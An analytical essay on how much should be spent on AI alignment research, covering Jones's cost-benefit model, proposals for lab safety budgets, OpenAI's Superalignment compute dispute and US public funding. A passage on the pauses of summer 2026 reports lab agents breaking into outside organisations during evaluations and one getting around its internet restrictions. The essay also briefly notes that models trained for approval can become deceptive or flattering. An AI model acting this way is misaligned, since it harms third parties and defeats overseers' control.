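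The asteroid budget also depends on how much work remains. NASA expects it to fall from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million the year after, because NEO Surveyor will be largely paid for. The most expensive part of the job would then be done, so a comparison of 2028 budgets would make planetary defence look far more neglected than it is.

Vaccine funders can also cite a specific return. CEPI wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and modelling reported by THISDAY suggests that doing this for Covid-19 could have saved more than eight million lives. Expected pandemic losses exceed $700 billion a year, so preventing a thousandth of them would more than cover CEPI's $500 million. The same calculation for alignment would require an estimate of how much risk each project removes, which nobody has.

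A field can also be too small to use a large budget. Dividing the IEA countries' energy research budget among the world's roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers would give each about $45 million. Cancer research can spend billions because it has had decades to train scientists and build laboratories and trial networks. This limit can change, since philanthropists have increased their technical grants quickly, but new money may not attract useful work.

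### How Jones gets from the value of a life to a share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of the lives at stake rather than the budgets of other fields. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

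His main calculation counts only people alive today. Arguments for preventing human extinction often rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments don't need this premise, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones then assumes that without any spending on prevention, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. This is lower than the estimates in the survey he cites, in which the median answer from more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

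Effectiveness is the hardest part. If *x* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, Jones's formula for the remaining risk can be written as

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)ˣ].

The starting risk is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the fraction of it that money could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP on the problem would remove a fraction *ξ* of that removable part. Jones sets both *φ* and *ξ* to one half, so a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and unlimited money would reduce it no further than 0.5 per cent.

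Finally, he looks for the level of spending at which the consumption people give up is worth as much as the extra safety. His answer is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Halving the starting risk reduces the answer to 8.3 per cent. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the answer is 7.2 per cent. Caring about one future generation the size of today's population raises the answer to 29.5 per cent.

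Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also drew them at random ten million times, with the starting risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The justified spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the draws and zero in 33 per cent, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

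However, the main result fails a simple check, because the spending would cost about four times what its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but each period in his model lasts ten years. The model therefore compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If both cover ten years, the best amount to spend at a 1 per cent risk is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. The best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP at a 5 per cent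 risk, and the original 15.8 per cent at a 10 per cent risk. Jones's very large numbers can therefore still be justified for readers who accept the surveyed researchers' risk estimates, but not at his cautious 1 per cent.

### Lower risk and lower effectiveness

Even if this formula gives an answer of zero, a field as small as alignment doesn't necessarily have too much money. Jones defines effectiveness by what spending a full year of GDP, about $31 trillion, would achieve. His formula then makes the first billion dollars barely more productive than the average billion, but most research fields probably get much more from their first billion than from their thousandth.

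Earlier in the paper, Jones uses a simpler assumption that allows for this. He supposes that spending 1 per cent more reduces the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level. Doubling the budget would then lower a 1 per cent risk only to about 0.993 per cent. Even this small reduction justifies spending a lot of money, because the stakes are so high.

The amount follows from the neglect formula. Spending should rise until an extra dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit, which happens when

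*X* = *L* × *δ* × *η*.

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Multiplying by a 1 per cent risk gives $34 trillion, and multiplying by 0.01 for effectiveness gives $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Fall in risk from 1% more spending | Justified spending per year |
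|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | $170 billion |
| 1% | 0.01% | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | 0.001% | $3.4 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | $340 million |

The world now spends roughly $1 billion a year on AI safety research. This is less than the justified amount in every row of the table except the last, where both the risk and the effectiveness are a tenth of Jones's values. The table leaves out people outside the United States. Including them would raise the justified amounts, though other countries could then share the cost.

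In slides from August 2025, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion. By the same simple formula, spending $100 billion a year is justified only if the risk is at least about 3 per cent, assuming effectiveness stays at 0.01. That threshold is below the median answers in the survey, but some people could reasonably put the risk lower still.

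The effectiveness figure is a guess, and Jones says only that it seems plausible. Treating it as constant is also a simplification, because a field might make no progress for years and then find a method that works. The table still shows what a person must believe to support a particular budget.

The value placed on a life could also be wrong. Chevalier estimates the value that US spending on asteroid defence implies for an American life. She adds the risk of a civilisation-ending impact to the risk of a smaller asteroid hitting American territory, and guesses that NASA's work has halved the total. Over ten years, this lowers each American's chance of dying by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of about $3 billion. That implies about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon.

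Using $750,000 instead of $10 million would cut the table's $34 billion to about $2.6 billion, and the two rows at $3.4 billion to about $260 million, well below what the world spends now. But low spending on asteroids may not reflect what people want. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 per cent of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA and 60 per cent called it a top priority. She suggests that voters find it hard to judge how much spending is enough when a danger is so unlikely, and that this is even harder for AI because the probability is a matter of opinion.

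### The case for spending less

Some critics doubt that the risk is anywhere near 1 per cent. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the danger from AI more speculative in his discussion of Jones's paper than that from Covid-19, which was plainly killing people, or from climate change, whose trends are easier to predict. He considers the survey of AI researchers weak evidence because people answering such questions bunch small and large probabilities together, give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and are influenced by how the questions are framed. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society of AI researchers, who objects that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

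If the true risk over ten years were 1 in 100,000, the simple formula would justify only $34 million a year, about a thirtieth of present spending, even with Jones's assumption about effectiveness. Someone with this view could still support AI safety research because it makes products more reliable, but not because it might prevent a catastrophe.

Other critics accept the risk but doubt that money can yet reduce it. Lashkari points out that the Covid-19 response had a clear price and purpose, but nobody can say exactly what spending to prevent an AI catastrophe would buy. He also questions whether spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. If reducing the risk requires slowing development, governments need laws and agreements more than research grants.

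Timing makes this objection stronger, because researchers can only experiment on existing systems, and their findings may not apply to the more capable ones that cause the danger. Lashkari notes that people learn about a technology's risks as they adopt it, which Jones's model leaves out. A government might therefore do better to save its money until it knows more. But training researchers takes years, and they may be needed before the evidence is clear.

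Uncertainty can also favour spending more. Lashkari raises the possibility that a cautious government would choose the policy with the best result under the worst plausible assumptions. Such a government would spend heavily if the worst case is a high risk that research can reduce, but under this rule it would have no reason to spend if the worst case is a high risk that research cannot reduce at all.

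Doubling the field's present spending would be justified even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe only slightly. At $10 million a life, an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers that chance by 3 in 10 million. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would have to believe that the money would remove about 0.003 per cent of it. Someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would have to believe that the money would remove 3 per cent of it, which is much harder to believe. Doubts about the size of the risk therefore weaken the case for a modest increase more than doubts about the research's effectiveness do, unless the research is almost certain to fail.

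### A third of AI research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) makes the best-known proposal for a specific amount. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It asks large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which it describes as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

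They argue that society has its priorities badly wrong, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. Bigger models will probably not solve problems such as how to supervise systems that produce false but convincing answers, so someone has to work on these directly. They also think that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. They admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, but infer from how little of it exists that more might help.

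These reasons would support a tenth or a half as well as one third, and the paper has no calculation that links the fraction to the size of the risk.

The proposal would also require less alignment research than it seems. Bengio and colleagues count work on bias, robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against AI-assisted attacks and influence campaigns toward the target. A public funder could meet much of it with research it already supports, and a company could count work on the security of its products. Both could reach a third without doing much more to make advanced systems pursue the right goals.

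Spending a fixed fraction of the AI budget on safety makes more sense for labs than for governments. A lab's capabilities research helps to create the danger and competes with safety research for the same chips and staff, so the two budgets should reasonably grow together. A government's AI budget also pays for uses such as weather forecasting and medical imaging. Spending more on those would hardly change the risk from advanced AI, but the rule would still require the government to spend more on safety.

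Devoting a third of their research compute and staff to safety would be a very large change for the labs. Anthropic reported using 6 per cent of its research compute for safety, and would have to increase that share more than fivefold. If OpenAI spends $25 billion on research compute in 2026, a third would be about $8 billion. Labs could probably find uses for more compute, because experiments on large models are expensive and AI systems now carry out some of the research. People are much scarcer. A third of the more than 11,000 employees at the four leading labs would be about 3,700, roughly ten times the number an outside firm counted working on safety there and six times the estimated number of technical safety researchers in the world.

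Compute for safety research need not all come from other research. Gan models a lab that takes it from the services it provides to customers, mostly early on. With a budget equal to 11.5 per cent of those services over the period of rapid AI progress, this approach came within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule he tested that also allowed cuts to research. But his model assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount, and that the danger ends when the rapid progress does. Without those assumptions, a lab might need a different schedule.

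A third of the US government's $3.3 billion non-defence AI research budget would be $1.1 billion a year. That is more than 100 times the yearly cost of the NSF safety programme, but only about 15 per cent of the National Cancer Institute's budget. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and accepted Jones's effectiveness value of 0.01 could justify spending that much, whatever it spent on other AI research. If it thought effectiveness was ten times lower, it could justify only about a third of that amount.

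## Why do AI labs pay for alignment research?

AI labs almost certainly spend several times as much on AI safety as governments do, even though standard economics predicts that companies will pay for too little alignment research and that governments will fill the gap. The prediction follows from the knowledge being largely a public good, meaning that people who didn't pay for it benefit anyway. If one lab publishes a way to keep models honest, its rivals can copy it, and people who never use any lab's products are a little safer. The labs still have good commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research, but those reasons are much weaker for work that is slow to produce benefits, delays a product or tests the lab's own claims.

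### Private value and public value

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 to society but only 5 to the company that would pay for it. The company would lose 5, so it turns the project down, although society would have gained 90. A government could pay for the whole project, or offer the company a grant of slightly more than 5. If the project were worth 12 to the company, the company would fund it anyway, and a grant would mostly save the company money.

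The gap between social and private returns is smaller for most corporate research. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, which uses three decades of data on US firms, puts the social return on research at about four times the private return. At that ratio, a project worth 100 to society would be worth 25 to the company, which would still profit from spending 10 on it. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that companies pay for a lot of research that also helps others.

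The gap is far wider for research that prevents catastrophes. Suppose a lab is worth $2 trillion, and a project reduces by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The project is worth $2 million to the lab's shareholders as investors. US agencies use a value of $10 million per life, and at that rate the project is worth $3.4 billion to Americans, 1,700 times as much. The shareholders presumably value their own lives too, but counting the lives of 10,000 shareholders at the same rate adds only $100,000.

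*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same point with cars. Faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as customers, so a manufacturer that thinks only about its customers will spend too little on brakes. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

Alignment research isn't a pure public good, because a lab can keep its methods secret. Secrecy gives the lab a larger share of the benefit but reduces the total benefit, because rivals without those methods keep building less safe models.

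### What the labs get for their money

The clearest commercial return comes from training on human feedback. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the first model until its answers score well on those predictions. The method came out of alignment research, and it turned language models into assistants that people would pay for.

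Labs can profit from this kind of safety work even if nobody holds them responsible for accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a lab's model as a chatbot. If it gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay more for a safer model. In Tsoy's model, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

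cost = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^*β*.

Here *n* is the amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* sets the size of the avoidable cost, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduces it. If *β* is one half, halving the avoidable cost takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as much. At some point more training costs more than it saves. The lab may stop before the point that would be best for the industry as a whole, because the agencies keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the fee. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

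Customers can only pay for safety they can recognise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback works well for teaching useful behaviour, but training models too hard for approval can make them deceptive or flattering. Customers will notice some of this, but they are much less likely to notice a mistake in work that no human rater can follow. The market therefore gives labs less reason to find a replacement for human feedback than it gave them to adopt it.

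Labs also need safety research to satisfy their own release rules, though they can change those rules. The *International AI Safety Report* describes OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards for models with "High" capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, and halts development of models with "Critical" capabilities until the safeguards are good enough. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, research that lets a lab release it a month earlier is worth roughly $1 billion.

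Alignment work also helps labs hire. Askell and colleagues assume in most of their analysis that companies seek only profit, but they call this a kind of worst case because the people who run and work for AI companies care how their products affect others. A lab that wants to employ such people has to offer them serious safety work.

New laws give the labs another reason. The EU's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks, and California requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the labs' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A lab that has already done alignment research can probably comply more cheaply, and may have influenced what the law requires.

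Lawsuits are a weaker incentive. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the lab can blame the company that built the application or the person who used it. A company also can't lose more than it has, so a $2 trillion lab faces the same maximum loss whether it causes $2 trillion of damage or $200 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which companies take too little care if poor profits threaten their survival more than lawsuits do, and may take too much if lawsuits are the bigger threat.

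Finally, experiments cost the labs less. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the labs have already spent that money. They also have internal models more capable than any they have released. If this lowers the cost of the project in the example from 10 to 4, a company that values it at 5 will go ahead. But the lab still has to use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model.

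### Where the commercial case is weak

Long-term theoretical research may never help the company that pays for it. OpenAI says that conceptual and theoretical ideas may not fit any one organisation's plans, and that labs have no special advantage in many useful kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to study problems that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. A company whose future depends on those methods has little reason to prepare for that.

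Research can also cost a lab money by revealing a problem. If a test suggests that a model is deceiving its users, the lab may have to delay the release and lose customers to a rival. Askell and colleagues think the pressure to avoid such delays depends on how valuable it is to be first. They note that latecomers in many industries do better, because they can learn from the leader's work and wait for clearer regulation. If this is true of AI, a delay costs labs less than they fear.

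Economists who assume a large prize for coming first reach more pessimistic conclusions. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each company devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more companies join the race. Companies may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would lose its chance at the prize and still be hurt by a catastrophe.

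*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race between three labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The racing labs take 18 months, with an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

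More safety research helps much less in this model. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent. This is partly because Gan assumes that returns diminish quickly. In his formula, five times as much safety compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured how quickly returns actually diminish. If they diminish much more slowly, alignment funding would reduce the risk more than he predicts.

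Labs also have a conflict of interest when they check their own claims. A lab often keeps private what it trained a model on, what went wrong and how the model did in internal tests, so customers can't easily reward the lab with the safer model. Outsiders also have reason to doubt good results from a company that profits from them. The *International AI Safety Report* finds few outside assessments of whether labs follow their safety frameworks, and no standard audit.

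### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20 per cent of its existing compute over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said the team never got anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more between budgets.

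One source said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 compute every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The team of about 25 published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said that a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

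OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that another eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent of the compute, on the oldest hardware.

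OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfil it. A fifth of its 2023 compute is now a small part of its total, which makes the pledge much easier to meet.

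The team's shortage of compute is harder to dispute, since the anonymous accounts match what Leike said publicly. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the dispute over Altman can't be the main cause, and the company was more likely giving the chips to work that would bring benefits sooner.

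The company's response to Leike fits this explanation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing models in development much more than theories about future ones. Tests of a model that OpenAI is about to sell have commercial value, which research on superintelligence may not have for years.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It removed this commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are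 blazing ahead".

The company itself cited competitive pressure as a reason, which is unusually direct evidence of that pressure. The reason is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models. The new policy adds published risk reports and outside reviews, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Economic models support only part of Anthropic's argument. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because the lab's rivals slow down only somewhat in response. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a credible promise by one company should make the others more cautious. Neither result suggests that a pause by one lab would leave the world less safe, though a pause could do so if that lab was much more careful than its rivals and lost its influence over them.

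The change also weakens a reason to pay for alignment research. While the promise was in force, Anthropic could have lost the income from its next model if it failed to develop adequate protections. Now the company is freer to continue without them.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Both labs nevertheless paused some of their work after their own systems caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security measures. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after another agent got around its internet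 restrictions.

These decisions to pause are evidence that a lab can stop on its own despite competition. But the break-ins were public and traceable, and they threatened the labs with lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, so the companies stood to bear much of the harm themselves. The pauses are weaker evidence about whether a lab would stop for a danger that only its researchers could see.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a model of two competing companies. When neither company is ahead, both pause if their technology is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race if it is far more capable. Faster progress in safety makes a pause more likely but does not rule out a race. Publicly funded alignment research might therefore help by making it easier for labs to pause, as well as through the methods it produces.

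Some staff found the response inadequate. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned soon afterwards. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had not, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He also described alignment as a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve and that needs more than extra effort. Labs may have to spend more on alignment to keep staff like Robinson, though they can also hire less worried people to replace them.

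### The labs' reply

The labs say that critics overlook safety research because it is spread across their teams. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave this answer to the Bloomberg columnist whose count of safety staff appeared in Mint. OpenAI argues that much alignment work has to be closely tied to building and releasing models. After the leaders of its Superalignment team left, OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, treated this move as a possible improvement but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

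Alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model can test ideas on it early and get their fixes into the product. But they may also spend more of their time on problems that affect the next release, and outsiders cannot tell how much alignment work a team does if it also does other work.

The labs also publish much of their research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which counts technical work on safety and reliability as governance research, finds that a handful of companies dominate the field. Publishing helps rivals, but it also attracts researchers, and a lab may gain from safer competitors if an accident at one company would bring stricter rules for all. Outsiders see only what each lab releases, so they can't know how many unwelcome results it withholds.

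## Why have governments spent so little?

Governments have spent little on alignment research mainly because no agency was responsible for funding it, and because national AI plans focused on growth and competition with other countries. Budget cuts matter in the United States today, but they don't explain the years before 2023, when science budgets were growing and NSF had still not issued a call for research on safe AI. Low public pay, cautious reviewers and doubts about the risk probably also had some effect, though the evidence for each is weaker.

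### No agency had the task

A research agency usually funds work that its founding law requires or that its minister or own departments request. Each department covers an established field, and its staff write calls for proposals in that field. When the agency divides its budget, nobody argues for a problem that belongs to no department.

The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 allowed NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to fund alignment research but didn't require them to. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the act directed NSF to fund AI research and education, and to look into a shared national supply of computing power. It also directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NSF didn't issue its first call for alignment research proposals until 2023.

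Grant agencies were slow to respond even to AI as a whole. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) counted 19,459 US government grants for AI research between January 2017 and May 2023. Agencies awarded about 3,200 a year, and AI's share of all grants stayed at 8 to 9 per cent from 2017 to 2022, although the technology changed greatly.

The same data are evidence against the idea that officials simply left AI research to industry. Companies received 23 per cent of AI grants, compared with 6 per cent of grants in all other fields. But of the companies whose size Schoeberl and Dohmen could find, 78 per cent had 100 employees or fewer. Officials may have been willing to support small firms while expecting a company like OpenAI to pay for making its own models safe, much as carmakers pay for their own crash tests. That would still leave out research that no single company has much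 reason to fund. CSIS gives interpretability as an example.

### The case for waiting

Some restraint in spending was reasonable while the field was young. Before large language models, alignment researchers worked mostly on theory or very simple systems, and they disagreed about which problems would matter. A public funder has to define a topic, find reviewers and judge whether a project succeeded. If nobody can say what success would look like, applicants may relabel work they already planned as alignment research. Philanthropists could fund a few exploratory groups in the meantime, so waiting seemed to do little harm.

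The field's history somewhat supports this view. The projects funded in 2015 covered much more than alignment, and Coefficient Giving greatly expanded its technical grants in 2025 partly because better models had made experiments more practical.

But governments often pay for research before anyone has defined the problem well. CSIS points out that US agencies supported the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, decades before companies built today's AI products. Some alignment problems were also clear early on, including the supervision problem that Paul Christiano described in 2015. A programme of $5 million a year would have taken about 0.06 per cent of NSF's $7.8 billion budget for fiscal 2018 and could have supported several university groups. At that time, the lack of clear problems was a good argument only against a programme much larger than this.

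The argument that alignment lacks workable research problems is weaker now. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 funding round drew more than 800 applications. Some were surely bad, or were other research relabelled as alignment, but a field with that many proposals has problems that people know how to work on.

### Reviewers and reputation

Expert review can put a new subject at a disadvantage even if most reviewers are fair. Suppose three people review each proposal, and a proposal is funded if at least two of them rate it excellent. A proposal on an established question has a 70 per cent chance of an excellent rating from each reviewer. An equally good proposal on alignment has a 50 per cent chance, because some reviewers don't know the subject. If the ratings are independent, the established proposal is funded 78 per cent of the time and the alignment proposal 50 per cent.

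Now suppose the agency has less money and demands three excellent ratings. The established proposal's chance falls to 34 per cent and the other's to 12.5 per cent, so the established one goes from being about 1.6 times as likely to win to 2.7 times as likely. A tight budget therefore increases the disadvantage of having reviewers who don't know the field. NSF's programme officers can depart from their reviewers' advice, which should reduce the effect.

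On the available figures, AI grants don't seem unusually hard for newcomers to get. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that repeat recipients made up 61 per cent of AI grant recipients, against 70 per cent across all fields. This doesn't show how reviewers treat alignment in particular, but NSF did make safety awards through its review process once it asked for such research in 2023. Safety research had lacked a call for proposals until then, and reviewers don't write the calls.

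Doubts about the risk and the people worried about it may also have limited spending, but their effect is harder to judge. Many scientists considered a catastrophe caused by a future AI system speculative. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money, so an official could easily have seen alignment as one movement's cause. Once NSF had decided to act, that association didn't stop it from accepting Open Philanthropy's money for its 2023 programme, but it may have discouraged other agencies from starting their own.

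"AI safety" became a political problem in Washington in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The Trump administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration's main AI strategy never uses the phrase "AI safety", but it calls for research on making AI systems understandable and controllable. The administration seems to have disliked the politics of AI safety more than the technical work.

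### What followed the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, this section calls for a new technology programme led by DARPA, the military research agency. The House Science Committee adds that CAISI and NSF should also prioritise these subjects. It describes control as keeping AI systems under human control, which is close to alignment, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China, which is closer to security.

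The administration's reason was practical and didn't depend on believing in a future catastrophe. According to the plan, as quoted in Breaking Defense, technologists often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, which makes such models hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

But the plan only makes recommendations, and the money has to come from Congress or existing agency budgets. Six months later, the House Science Committee described what NSF had done in line with the plan. NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories and promised $75 million for open AI models for science, to which the chip company Nvidia would add $77 million. It had also announced an operations centre for its shared computing resource. The committee mentioned no new money for interpretability, control or robustness.

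The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists these subjects among about ten areas of basic AI research but gives them no budget of their own. The new investments planned for the agency's AI institutes are in AI for science and the overlap between AI and quantum computing. Some interpretability projects will probably win grants from the general AI budget, but they will have to compete with the other AI research it funds.

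DARPA may well have spent more than these lists suggest. It had experience to build on, having run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and it can start projects within its existing budget. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) summarises the main AI items in the fiscal 2026 defence budget, which include an extra $40 million to support cooperation with Australia and Britain but nothing on interpretability or control. The summary would probably have included a large new sum for the DARPA programme, but it might have left out a smaller one.

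The plan gave CAISI, which is part of NIST, the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks. But CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would pay for about ten people at the average cost of an Anthropic employee. Little of it would count as alignment research, because CAISI's duties are mostly testing, standards and agreements with companies. NIST also manages $7.4 billion for semiconductor research over several years, which gives a fair idea of what the US government will pay for when it sees a technology as a matter of national competition.

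### Can governments afford the specialists?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies. He hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". A shortage of experts could also hold back research grants, because an agency without specialists will find it harder to write a good call for proposals or tell Congress what it needs.

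Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the right figure was closer to $100 million and proposed raising it in an amendment, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need.

The pay gap between government and private labs explains the size of government testing centres better than it explains the lack of grants. Testing requires government staff who can do what lab researchers do, but a grant programme can rely on outside reviewers and a few officials who know the field, as NSF's 2023 programme did.

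### What happened to NSF's budget

NSF's appropriations grew from $7.8 billion in fiscal 2018 to $9.9 billion in 2023, including one-off supplements. The agency therefore had room for a small alignment programme in those years. Its budget has since shrunk slightly, and the Trump administration has twice asked Congress to cut it by more than half.

| Fiscal year | Stage | NSF budget |
|---|---|---|
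| 2025 | Agency's spending plan | $8.83 billion |
| 2026 | President's request | $3.90 billion |
| 2026 | Enacted by Congress | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | President's request | $3.96 billion |
| 2027 | House bill | $7.0 billion |
| 2027 | Senate bill | $8.83 billion |

The 2027 request leaves out $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which the administration wants to fund separately.

Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president requested for 2026, but this was still less than NSF received in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports a fall of 3 per cent. The table shows a fall of 1 per cent because it excludes $234 million for construction in 2025 that Congress approved and President Trump cancelled.

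The administration at first tried to protect AI from the cuts. Its 2026 request named AI as one of three "critical activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that AI and quantum research would keep the previous year's funding. The 2027 request would cut NSF's AI spending by 32 per cent, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. AI's share of the agency's budget would still rise, from 11 to 17 per cent, because most other fields would lose more.

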